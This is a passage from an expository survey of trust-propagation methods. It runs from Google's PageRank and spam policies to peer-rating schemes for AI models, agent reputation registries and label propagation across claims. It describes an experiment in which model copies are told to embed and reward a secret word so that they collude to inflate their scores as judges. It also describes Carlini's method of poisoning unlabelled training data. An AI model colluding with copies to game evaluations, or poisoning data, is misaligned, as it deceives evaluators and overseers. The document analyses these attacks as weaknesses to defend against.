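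This is the clearest known statement that PageRank at Google had come to mean closeness to good pages instead of how often a random surfer would visit a page. Kim was a senior engineer describing his employer's system, but the document is a set of notes, not a transcript or sworn testimony. The phrase is too short to confirm that Google uses the kth closest seed, and it would also loosely fit TrustRank, whose scores fall with distance.

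The US Department of Justice's notes of an earlier call, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describe PageRank as one factor in the quality signals. Google uses more than 100 basic signals, so a page close to the seeds does not automatically rank well.

Content farms had shown why links were not enough. These sites paid students 50 cents an article, according to Kim, and published thousands of articles on each subject. Nayak recalled that Google had a signal based partly on how many other pages linked to a page, and that the farms forced its engineers to develop new signals. Kim started the page quality team around the time the farms appeared, 17 years before the call.

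In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ruled on how Google must remedy its illegal monopoly in search. His *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) calls PageRank "a key quality signal" and cites the notes of Kim's call. The plaintiffs wanted Google to share its quality measures with competitors, arguing that Google had built them with its users' data. Mehta refused because the measures are "constructed largely from sources other than user data".

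PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* gives a stronger version, attributing to Allan the statement that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself". In the opinion, those words come from a question the plaintiffs' lawyer asked Allan. Mehta quotes the question to show that the plaintiffs seemed to accept that few quality signals depend on user data, and he doesn't quote Allan's answer. The opinion therefore contains no finding about how much of the quality score comes from links and how much from the page.

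### Buying or renting a trusted position

Ranking by the second or third closest seed makes it harder to profit from a false link, but it doesn't stop a spammer from taking over a page that already has honest links. In the example, a spammer who buys H gets its distances of 3 from P and 4 from Q, and ranks first with k = 2 without deceiving the owner of either seed. Any value of k that ranks an honest page well will still rank it well after a spammer buys it. TrustRank has the same problem, since a site that is sold keeps receiving trust from the honest pages that link to it.

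The usual way to buy a position close to known good sites is to register a domain name that its owner has let lapse. People may take years to remove their links to the old site, and many never do. TrustRank requires each seed to have an identifiable institution behind it, but this protects only the seeds themselves, not the sites they link to.

In March 2024, Google added expired domain abuse to its spam policies. The rule covers buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its standing in search results and filling it with content of little value. One of Google's examples is a casino site on a domain formerly owned by a primary school.

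A spammer can also rent a position on a site that its owner continues to run. A newspaper might let a coupon company run a discount section on its site for a share of the income. If H is the newspaper and its front page links to the coupon page with a length of 1, the coupon page is at distance 5 from its second closest seed. It ranks behind H but ahead of X, whose owner had to trick a seed. If the search engine scores whole sites instead of pages, the coupon section gets the newspaper's full score.

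Google's second new policy, on site reputation abuse, deals with this practice. It originally applied to pages that an outside company published with little or no oversight from the host, to benefit from the host's ranking. Google began enforcing it in May 2024, at first only through manual action by its staff. In November 2024 it dropped the oversight condition, so a host could no longer defend a rented section by showing that its own editors were involved.

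Links alone aren't enough to distinguish a newspaper's own travel section from a rented one, because the front page may link to both in the same way. Someone has to find out who produced the section and why it is on that site. Human review of the seed sites doesn't provide this information, and even a recent review of the newspaper itself might not.

The policy also affects publishers who regard these partnerships as ordinary business. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. It is examining whether Google treats publishers unfairly when it demotes their sites for carrying content from commercial partners, and aimed to finish within 12 months. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google called the inquiry misguided and argued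 the policy protects users and honest sites from businesses that pay for a place in the results.

Both sides have a reasonable point. A coupon page doesn't become more useful because a newspaper hosts it, so it shouldn't inherit the newspaper's rank. But a newspaper can be responsible for pages it didn't write, and a rule that applies regardless of its editors' involvement will sometimes demote pages they checked carefully.

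### Secrecy as a defence

Google also defends its rankings by keeping the scores secret. Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its data about web pages, including a spam score for each page in its index. Competitors could use the scores to avoid spending effort on worthless pages. Mehta limited the disclosure to a single snapshot and excluded PageRank and the other quality measures.

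Google appealed the ruling in January 2026 and asked for it to be put on hold during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). In an affidavit, Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, warned of the danger of disclosure, writing that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, 2026).

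Reid was concerned that a competitor might lose the data through a leak or a break-in. She wrote that spammers commonly buy or hack legitimate sites and replace the content with spam, and that a list of spam scores would help them choose sites that Google considers low risk. The argument is convincing for this kind of attack, because a spammer who buys lapsed domains has to guess which of them a search engine still trusts, and the list would make that much easier.

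It is less clear how much protection secrecy gives now. In the notes of his call, Nayak claimed that a few hundred searches and their results would be enough to approximate some of Google's signals. He was talking about what competitors might learn, but spammers could use the same method. Kim likewise thought that outsiders could easily reverse engineer the quality score, because it is mostly a property of the site and changes little between searches. He was less worried about the leaked documentation, which named parts of the ranking system without giving the exact curves and thresholds.

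All three work for Google, and their arguments each supported the company's case for sharing less. The court's snapshot would also go out of date as Google rescored pages and spammers bought new sites. It could still be useful for some time if the scores are as stable as Kim suggested.

Some of the earlier defences don't depend on secrecy. A group of false pages can gain only a limited amount from a given amount of incoming trust, even if the attacker knows the formula, the seeds and every score. Secrecy helps by making it harder for an attacker to find and obtain a useful link or site, which the limit doesn't prevent.

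The appeal could change the order. The Justice Department and a group of states have also appealed, because they consider the remedies too weak. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) still carried a notice that the court had not scheduled oral argument.

### Extending ratings of news sites

Researchers outside the search companies have used links for the narrower task of estimating how reliable a news site is. Journalists and rating organisations assess news sites by hand, but they can cover only a small fraction of them, and unreliable sites often disappear and return under new names. Existing ratings can serve as seeds, or as examples from which a program learns the pattern of links around a reliable site.

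Burdisso and colleagues (2024) used the links between news sites to estimate how reliable each site is. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with scores from journalists. When they used the estimates to classify sites as reliable or unreliable, they got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.81 out of 1. The estimates therefore put most sites in roughly the right order, but a program that relied on them alone would misclassify many individual sites.

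Carragher and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the links into and out of news sites, and on statistics that marketers use to judge a site's standing in search engines. They reported an F1 score of 0.96 on an existing collection of political news sites. This score is not directly comparable with scores from studies that used different sites and labels. They also used the links to look for unreliable sites that nobody had yet listed, which is closer to what is needed in practice.

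CrediBench, a 2025 project, greatly increased the size of the network. Its first release covers a public web crawl from December 2024 and contains 45 million sites and a billion links. In its tests, both the links and the page text helped predict expert ratings.

The network covers many more sites than researchers can test it on. They can measure its errors only on sites that experts have rated, and experts tend to rate widely read sites. Those sites usually have plenty of links, which makes them the easiest to judge by links. A new or obscure site may have almost none, so a high F1 score on well-known sites is weak evidence of how well the program will do there. TrustRank had the same weakness.

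A rating can also go out of date when a site changes hands, as happens with expired domains. If someone buys a reliable local newspaper's site and fills it with invented stories, the old links will keep supporting the old rating until other sites remove them or someone reads the stories and changes the rating.

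## Trust scores among AI models and agents

Since 2025, researchers have tried trust propagation on networks of AI models that rate or hire one another. These models can produce new ratings on request, whereas links between websites go out of date.

### Models as judges

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models by how well their answers fit a written list of values, called a constitution. One constitution describes kindness, another conservatism and a third deep ecology. A program takes a question, usually from a Reddit forum, collects answers from two models and has a model judge which answer fits the constitution better. The models that answer don't see the constitution, and the judge isn't told which models wrote the answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the program records a tie if the judge's choice changes with the order.

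The program then fits a statistical model to these choices. It gives each judge i and each answering model j a short list of numbers, and combines the two lists into a strength, s_ij. Judge i prefers model j's answer to model k's with probability

s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik + λ_i√(s_ij s_ik))

where λ_i measures how readily the judge declares a tie. From the strengths, the program estimates T_ij, the chance that judge i would pick j's answer as the best of all. This table of trust goes into EigenTrust, and each model's score becomes

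t_j = Σ t_i T_ij

so a judge's opinion counts for more if the judge itself scores well.

The calculation starts with equal scores for all models, but any other starting scores would give the same result. Unlike Kamvar's EigenTrust, the standard version has no pre-trusted nodes and no restart. It uses no human-verified judgments, so a score measures the group's weighted agreement about a model, whether or not people would share that view.

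Chang and colleagues assume that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution also judges that behaviour better. They think this is probably true of kindness but may not be of plain speaking. EigenTrust similarly assumed that peers who provide good files also rate other peers honestly, and spies exploited this by providing good files while giving malicious peers high ratings.

The main test used eight models from 2025 and about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for kindness, with about 17 per cent of the total trust, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked last, with about 9 per cent, so Gemini's judgments counted about twice as much as Llama's. Kimi K2 ranked first for deep ecology and last for conservatism. The rankings also differed from the models' ratings of themselves. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself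 the lowest marks but ranked third.

### Checks against people and exam answers

Seven people, some of them from the research team, each judged the kindness of the same models' answers to about 50 questions. Chang and colleagues measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between the shares of trust each judge gave the eight models. This distance averaged 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate one another's.

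The figure for people is too low because it includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Excluding those pairs raises it to 0.366, which makes people look closer to the models than to one another. But each person supplied only about 400 judgments, and chance variation between such small samples would also increase the measured distances between people. Either way, the distances are large compared with the spread in EigenBench's final kindness scores, which are only about 0.19 from equal scores for all eight models.

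A second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their actual scores on the questions, so agreement among models can indicate ability. This is weaker support for the kindness scores, because capable models often agree on a science question simply by finding the right answer.

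### A secret word

A developer could get round the anonymous judging by having its models put a signal in their answers and favour any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues tested this with three ordinary versions of GPT 4.1 Mini and up to five copies instructed to use and reward the word "plebeian". The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The ordinary versions' scores hardly moved, but this is limited reassurance because the researchers had rescaled those three scores to keep their average fixed.

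The copies did not always follow the instruction. Chang and colleagues expect that more obedient copies would dominate once they were a majority, but the formula suggests that they could do so sooner. Suppose two copies join three ordinary models. The ordinary judges find all five equally good and so give the copies 40 per cent of their trust, while the copies keep 99 per cent of theirs within the pair. If S is the copies' combined score, it settles when the trust flowing in equals the trust flowing out:

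0.4(1 − S) = 0.01S

This gives S = 0.98. The pair works like the closed group of pages that trapped the random surfer.

Chang and colleagues also describe a version with restarts, in which a chosen share of the trust returns at each step to the human judges' scores. They ran it with six models and two people but did not test it against the secret word. In the example, if the people also found all five models equally good, a restart share of 15 per cent would reduce the copies' total from 98 to 80 per cent, and a share of 50 per cent would reduce it to 57 per cent. The restart helps only moderately because the copies' answers are as good as any others, so the ordinary models keep sending them trust.

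### Copies and shared errors

False identities are easier to establish among models than on a social network, because a copy of a model needs only a new name and perhaps a different prompt, while a false account needs a real person to accept its friend request. In one test, Chang and colleagues made 25 judges from five models by giving each model five personas, and the choice of persona explained 79 per cent of the variation in scores. An operator who saw only the scores might easily mistake several personas of one model for different models.

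Copies of a model can also distort a ranking without anyone intending it. Suppose developers X and Y each enter one model, and each model rates answers in its own style 1.5 times as highly as answers in the other's. The two models score the same. If X enters two more copies, each X model gets 26 per cent of the trust and Y's model gets 21 per cent, although the answers have not changed. If half the trust at each step returned to human judges who rated all four models equally, each X model's lead over Y's model would shrink from 22 per cent to 9 per cent of the Y model's score.

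Models from different developers can share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of them. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is

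k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

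Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the panel was also worth between 2.0 and 2.5 judges on three other datasets.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar but milder result, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones. It also compares two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training (a starting number for the random number generator, unrelated to the seeds of a trust ranking). Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

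Weighting judges unequally, as in EigenTrust, does little to solve this problem. Kohli tried two established weighting methods and found that, even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Neither method was EigenTrust. Under EigenTrust, if most models share a mistaken preference, the models whose answers satisfy it score higher and then count for more as judges. The Sybil defences built for social networks would not detect this, because they identify groups by their few links to honest members, and these models rate one another much as honest members do.

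EigenBench's evidence about models from the same developer is mixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined the group, Claude 4 Sonnet's kindness rating rose from 1530 to 1543, but Haiku's rating was 7 points lower with Sonnet in the group than without it.

### Reputation by topic

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, and they may hire other agents to do part of the work. They can then rate one another from experience, as peers did in file-sharing networks, but they don't just count good and bad results. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), agents played a game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row, but only 24 per cent at one whose two failures were far apart. EigenTrust's local rating would have been the same in both cases. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury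 and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in repeated negotiations identified a saboteur within a few games, but reached more agreements only when told how to use what they had learnt.

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, addresses a different weakness of a single score, which is that an agent trusted for medical work can pass that trust to an agent it hires for financial work. TrustFlow gives each agent a list of 384 numbers, called a vector. Its direction represents the subjects the agent is trusted in, and its length represents the amount of trust. The program also turns descriptions of jobs and users' searches into vectors, so that it can compare them with the agents'. The formula for agent j is

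R_j = α Σ w_ij f(R_i, e_ij) + (1 − α)T_j + C_j

- R_i is the reputation of agent i, which has dealt with j.
- w_ij is the share of i's outgoing trust that goes to j. Each agent's shares add up to 1.
- e_ij is the subject of their dealings, and f limits the transfer to that subject.
- T_j comes from j's own published content, and C_j from outside signals such as payments, web standing and endorsements.

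For example, suppose there are only two subjects, medicine and finance. An agent with a reputation of (3, 1) hires another for a financial job, so e is (0, 1). Under projection, the simplest of five possible rules, f passes on only the financial reputation, (0, 1).

T and C replace the restart at chosen seeds. An operator could use C to favour agents that a person has checked, but any agent with published content also receives some score through T. This partly restores the baseline score that ordinary PageRank gave to new pages.

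Seliuchenko argues that the scores always converge. If f never increases the difference between two vectors, then when the program runs from two different sets of starting scores, each round multiplies the total difference between the runs by at most α, so both end at the same scores.

Contrary to the paper's claim, one of the five rules, scalar-gated, does not meet this condition. The rule passes on an agent's whole vector, multiplied by how closely that vector matches the subject. If the subject is (1, 0), the vectors (4, 3) and (6, 2.5) are 2.06 apart before the transfer and 2.34 apart after it. The distance can grow by at most about 15.5 per cent, so the scores still settle when α is 0.85, but the guaranteed rate is much slower.

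TrustFlow also allows negative links, which moderators or other agents create by flagging spam or malicious behaviour. A flag subtracts β times the trust that an ordinary link would have added. The convergence proof requires α(1 + β) < 1, so β must stay below 0.18 when α is 0.85. In one test, severe flags reduced two malicious agents' reputations by 60 to 66 per cent and left honest agents' ranks unchanged. No attack test used false flags against honest agents.

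### TrustFlow's attack tests

All the results for TrustFlow come from an artificial network of 50 agents in eight subjects. Seliuchenko ran ten searches and measured precision as the share of the top five results whose subject matched the search. With only 50 results in total, each one changes precision by two percentage points.

| Attack | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Two finance agents boost each other and send links to popular agents | 78% |
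| Two medical agents do the same within medicine | 74% |
| An agent sends links through a clean intermediary | 78% |
| Five finance agents link in a ring | 80% |

Seliuchenko concludes that TrustFlow resists all four attacks or limits their damage. Precision is a poor measure of this because it counts a dishonest finance agent at the top of a finance search as a correct result, which may be why the ring appears to improve the ranking. Better evidence is that the malicious agents stayed in the bottom 30 per cent of the ranking.

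The attacks were also weak. As described, the attackers link to one another and to honest agents, but linking to others brings an agent no trust. Attackers need links from honest agents, and none of the tests included anything like EigenTrust's spies. Seliuchenko also did not test thousands of false agents, each with some published content to earn a share of T.

### A working registry

The largest public record of agents rating one another comes from *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared public databases. The standard provides for client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. The first registries opened on the main Ethereum network in January 2026.

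*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. About 173,000 agents had registered, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and listed a service. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
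| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source. Shared funding does not prove there was a single attacker, since one business may fund many people's accounts. But the largest groups also gave similar scores with identical labels to long series of agents, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

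At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task. The registry averages ratings and sets almost no limit on their size, so a single rating of about −155,000 would lower the average of an agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to zero. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether manipulation had cost anyone money.

Under the ERC-8004 standard, anyone who asks for an agent's average score must list the reviewers whose scores should count. Each user therefore chooses something like a set of seeds, but the standard does not use EigenTrust, and trust extends only one link from those reviewers. The standard's designers expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet.

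### Who would choose the seeds

There seems to be no public evidence of a working network that ranks AI agents by EigenTrust-style scores from chosen seeds. The closest product is OpenRank from Karma3 Labs, which advertises global rankings based on EigenTrust, but the early uses listed in a company press release carried by The Informer Post (2024) were an app marketplace and the social networks Lens and Farcaster. EigenCloud, a partner of Karma3 Labs, promotes ranking agents as another use and stresses that other computers verify each calculation. This verification can confirm that the program followed its formula, but not that the ratings were honest or the seeds well chosen.

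Designs for agent networks differ in how they choose seeds. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, the seeds can be agents that administrators endorse. The software package *atar trust* lets each user name a seed. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes computing the starting trust for each topic from records used to hold agents accountable. This reduces reviewing work but gives attackers a reason to falsify the records.

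*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a registry in which whoever coordinates a task relies on a gatekeeper and accepts any agent connected to that gatekeeper by a chain of sufficiently strong endorsements. Because one such chain is enough, the registry has the same weakness as the simple rule Levien rejected for Advogato.

*AgentValve* (2026), a system for authorizing payments between agents, limits the capacity that honest agents extend to others. As with Advogato's capacities, an attacker cannot get more from honest agents by adding false identities or raising the limits between them.

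## Extending human-verified judgments across AI claims

A model with a high trust score can still make a false statement, and someone reading its answer usually wants to know whether that particular statement is true. People can check only a few of the claims that AI systems produce, but trust might spread from those claims to the rest, as it spread from Gyöngyi's 178 seed sites to 31 million sites.

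Here the nodes would be claims, and the seeds would be claims that a person has checked and found true. The links are harder to define than web links, which somebody puts on a page. Two claims may be connected because one follows from the other, one cites the other, they are worded alike, or they merely don't contradict each other. TrustRank depends on approximate isolation, the assumption that good nodes seldom link to bad ones. These four relations differ greatly in how well they satisfy it.

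### Which links preserve truth

If a claim is true and another follows from it deductively, the second is also true, however many steps separate them. There is therefore no reason to reduce trust with distance, or to divide it among a claim's consequences when there are many. TrustRank's formula does both, through dampening and splitting, but neither makes sense for deductive links.

Most deductions need several premises, however. "Ann is older than Carol" follows from "Ann is older than Bob" and "Bob is older than Carol", but from neither alone. If a person has checked only one of the two, the program should pass nothing on, but TrustRank would still pass on a share. Adding up the shares also means that every extra premise raises the conclusion's score, even when uncertainty about that premise should lower it. If a conclusion needs ten premises, each with an independent 95 per cent chance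 of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) more cautiously gives anything derived from several inputs the lowest trust level among them.

If a claim implies something false, the claim must itself be false. This gives a firmer basis for spreading distrust than Anti-Trust Rank had on the web, although when several premises together imply something false, logic shows only that at least one of them is false. Trust can't be spread in the same way, because a false claim can imply a true one. For example, "All birds can fly" is false, but it implies that sparrows can fly, which is true.

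Somebody still has to decide which claims follow from which. If models do it, they will make mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did on this task even when they all agreed.

Citations are a less reliable way to extend human judgments to AI claims. On the web, trust passes from a page to the pages it links to. In AI answers, the doubtful claim is usually the one citing a source, so trust would have to pass the other way, from the source to the claim. But a false claim can cite an excellent source, just as a spam page can link to a university, so checking whether the source supports the claim requires reading both.

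Similar wording is an even worse basis for extending a judgment from one claim to another. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The drug raises blood pressure" differ by one word. The easiest way to make a true claim false is to change a name, a date or a number, so many of the claims worded most like a true one may be false.

Consistency is a weak criterion for linking claims. "The Danube is the longest river in Europe" is false, but it is consistent with all of chemistry. If the program links all claims that don't contradict each other, a true claim will link to false claims on other subjects about as often as false claims occur.

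### Four claims

Suppose a person has checked claim V and found it true. V links to A, which is true, and to X, which is false. A links to another true claim, B. All restarts go to V, and α is 0.85, so the scores are

V = 0.15

A = X = 0.425 × 0.15 = 0.064

B = 0.85 × 0.064 = 0.054

The false claim ties with A and outranks B because it is closer to V. The table also gives the scores after a reviewer removes X and after a careless reviewer removes A instead.

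| Claim | Status | Original score | X removed | A removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | True, checked | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| A | True | 0.064 | 0.128 | – |
| X | False | 0.064 | – | 0.128 |
| B | True | 0.054 | 0.108 | 0 |

The original ranking gets four of the six pairs right by the pairwise measure that Gyöngyi and colleagues used. A ranking that puts V first and treats the other three alike also gets four right, so following the links has added nothing. No choice of α would help, because A and X have the same position in the network and always get the same score.

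Removing X doubles the scores of A and B because V then has one link instead of two, even though the reviewer has learnt nothing new about A or B. Mistakenly removing A doubles X's score for the same reason, and B's score drops to zero because its only link came from A.

A program that distinguished between kinds of links could do much better. If A follows from V and B follows from A, both should get full trust, but if X is only worded like V, it should get none. In this example, the kind of link matters far more than the distance from V.

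### Spreading labels by similarity

Researchers in machine learning have long worked on a similar problem, which they call semi-supervised learning. They have labels for a few examples, such as images or documents, and want to use them to label many more. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, proposed a method that gives each unlabelled example the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

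f(i) = Σ w_ij f(j) / Σ w_ij

- f(i) is the value of example i. Labelled examples keep the value 1 or 0.
- w_ij is the strength of the link between i and j, which is larger the more alike they are.

The value is also the probability that a random walk starting at the example reaches an example labeled 1 before one labeled 0. Computing the values by repeated averaging is called label propagation. Unlike TrustRank, label propagation has no decay, and it uses the reviewer's rejections as well as the acceptances.

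The method needs claims labelled false as well as claims labelled true. If V is the only labelled claim among the four, every claim gets the value 1, including X. If the reviewer also labels X false, A and B still get 1, because a walk from either reaches V before it can reach X. This is a better result than TrustRank's. But if the program also links B to X because they are worded alike, and gives that link the same strength as the others, then A = (1 + B)/2 and B = (A + 0)/2, so A = 2/3 and B = 1/3. With the usual cut-off of ½, the program then rejects B, a true claim, because of one misleading link.

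Zhu and colleagues warned against fully trusting the network for much the same reason. When they used the method to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, most of the values were close to 1, so a cut-off of ½ labelled most of the images as 1s. The order of the values was still useful, and adjusting them to match the expected share of each digit greatly improved accuracy. In one trial with 92 of 2,200 images labelled, the adjusted method classified 97 per cent of the rest correctly.

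The method also did much better than the alternatives at sorting posts from online discussion groups, for instance into baseball and hockey. Zhu and colleagues suggested that this was because people quote one another, which connects posts that otherwise have few words in common. A quotation is good evidence that two posts are about the same subject, but much weaker evidence that both are true, since people often quote a statement to disagree with it.

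### Too many claims for the labels

AI systems can write claims far faster than people can check them, so the share of checked claims may become tiny. *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) analyses Zhu's method when the number of labels stays fixed and the number of unlabelled points grows without limit. In two or more dimensions, the method's values become almost the same everywhere, except for sharp spikes at the labelled points.

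The method chooses the values that fit the labels and minimize the sum of w_ij(f(i) − f(j))². A flat surface with a very narrow spike at each label makes this sum almost zero, because hardly any points lie on the sides of the spikes. In terms of the random walk, the walk takes so long to reach a labelled point that which one it reaches hardly depends on where it started.

Nadler and colleagues illustrated this with 3,000 points in two groups and two labelled points in each. With labels of +1 and −1 and a cut-off of zero, the exact solution put 45 per cent of the points in the wrong group, compared with half for random guessing. When label propagation was stopped after 1,000 rounds, before the values had settled, it got 17 per cent wrong.

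The values can keep their order even when they become nearly identical. In another test, with points in 20 dimensions, Nadler and colleagues found that the error at the best possible cut-off fell slightly as they added unlabelled points. But finding that cut-off would take more labels, and nearly identical values give no useful measure of confidence in any one of them.

The theorem covers points linked by how close they are, which would include claims that a program has turned into lists of numbers and compared. It does not cover networks of deductions or TrustRank's formula. *Semi-supervised Learning by Higher Order Regularization* (2011) gets around the theorem by changing the quantity that the method minimises. Nadler and colleagues also discuss an older method that builds the values from a few smooth patterns and does not collapse. They think it succeeds when different classes form dense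 clusters with sparse regions between them. Baseball and hockey posts might form such clusters, but true and false claims about one drug probably would not.

### A path from a true label to a false one

Unlabelled examples can also come from an attacker. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) attacked programs that learn to classify images from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Such a program predicts labels for the unlabelled images and trains on its high-confidence predictions as if a person had supplied them.

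Suppose the attacker wants the program to label a certain picture of a dog as a bird. The attacker finds a labelled picture of a bird and adds a series of unlabelled images that blend gradually from the bird into the dog. The program correctly labels the first image as a bird. The next is almost identical, so the program gives it the same label, and this continues until it labels the dog as a bird.

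When the added images made up 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled collection (50 images in a set of 50,000), the attack succeeded in 67 per cent of trials across three leading methods and three sets of images. At 0.5 per cent, it succeeded in 91 per cent. Attackers who knew none of the labelled images succeeded about half the time when they supplied 1 per cent of the collection.

Better learning methods were easier to attack. Carlini suspects this is because they learn more from the unlabelled examples. More human labels sometimes helped. On one set of images, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against one method from five in eight to one in eight, but the attack still succeeded seven times in eight against the most accurate method.

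An attacker might do the same with claims by publishing a series of statements that starts with a checked one and changes slightly each time until it ends with a false one. TrustRank's formula would largely stop this, because if each step passes on 85 per cent of the trust, only 0.03 per cent remains after 50 steps. The image programs have no such decay, because they treat every guess that passes the confidence threshold as a full label. A claim-checking system would lose this protection too if it turned its highest-scoring claims into new seeds.

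Reviewing the unlabelled examples would defeat the purpose of leaving them unlabelled. Carlini considers a quicker check, in which people discard images that look wrong without deciding what they show. This would catch crude blends, but when an image generator produced more natural steps between the two pictures, the attack still worked in nine trials out of ten. A slightly altered sentence would be even harder to spot, because it can read as naturally as the original.

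Carlini's best defence tracks how the program's guesses change during training. The guess for an ordinary image depends on many other images, while the guess for an attacker's image depends mostly on the attacker's other images. The defence used this difference to separate the two kinds perfectly on every task tested, but it requires training the program twice, and Carlini expects later attacks to get round it. Search engines had used much the same method to look for link farms.

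### Judging a source by its facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google scored websites by how often the facts on them were correct, without using links. Their programs extracted 2.8 billion statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages.

The calculation starts by assuming that every source is right 80 per cent of the time and estimates which facts are true. It then uses those estimates to revise each source's accuracy, and repeats both steps. If a source has accuracy A and a question has one true answer and n false ones, the source gives the true answer with probability A and each false answer with probability (1 − A)/n.

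Many of the errors came from the extraction programs, not the websites. Dong and colleagues give an example with eight pages and five extraction programs. Counting each program's reading of each page as a vote gives 12 votes for the USA as Obama's nationality and 12 for Kenya, although four pages state the USA and only two state Kenya. Their improved version estimates the reliability of the programs and the pages separately.

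The program can also start from facts that are already known. When Dong and colleagues set each source's starting accuracy by comparing the source with Freebase, a public database of facts, the average squared error of the improved version's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. This suggests that verified facts help a great deal. But Dong and colleagues also used Freebase to measure the error and describe no separate set of test facts, so some of the improvement may come from testing the program on the same facts used to set the starting accuracies.

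Dong and colleagues then checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand, looking at ten statements from each. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 failed because they had too many trivial statements, such as that a film on a Hindi film site is in Hindi, and none failed because its facts were false. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by the new fact-based score.

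The same approach would work on a language model, and unlike TrustRank it produces probabilities. If people check 1,000 of a model's claims and find 900 correct, that accuracy alone gives every other claim the same 90 per cent chance of being true, so it does not help to find the false ones. Finding them requires comparing the claims with other, independent sources. With A = 0.8 and n = 10, one source makes its answer 80 per cent probable if all the answers were equally likely beforehand. If three independent sources agree, the probability rises to 99.98 per cent, but if two of them copied from the third, it should stay at 80 per cent.

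Dong and colleagues left the problem of copying between sites unsolved at that scale. Language models can cause the same problem without copying each other, because they often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's judges did.

### When neighbours correct mistakes

Spreading labels does not always spread their errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a capable "student" model trained on the labels of a weaker "teacher" can become more accurate than the teacher if most wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours and the student tends to treat neighbours alike. Under these conditions, the student cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes without also mislabelling many examples that the teacher labelled correctly.

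If the student always treats neighbours alike, and some technical conditions hold, its error rate is at most

u + e(1 − 1.5c)

- u is how often the student disagrees with the teacher.
- e is the teacher's error rate.
- c measures how well the correct labels reach the wrong ones. If c is 1, any large group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least half of the wrongly labelled ones.

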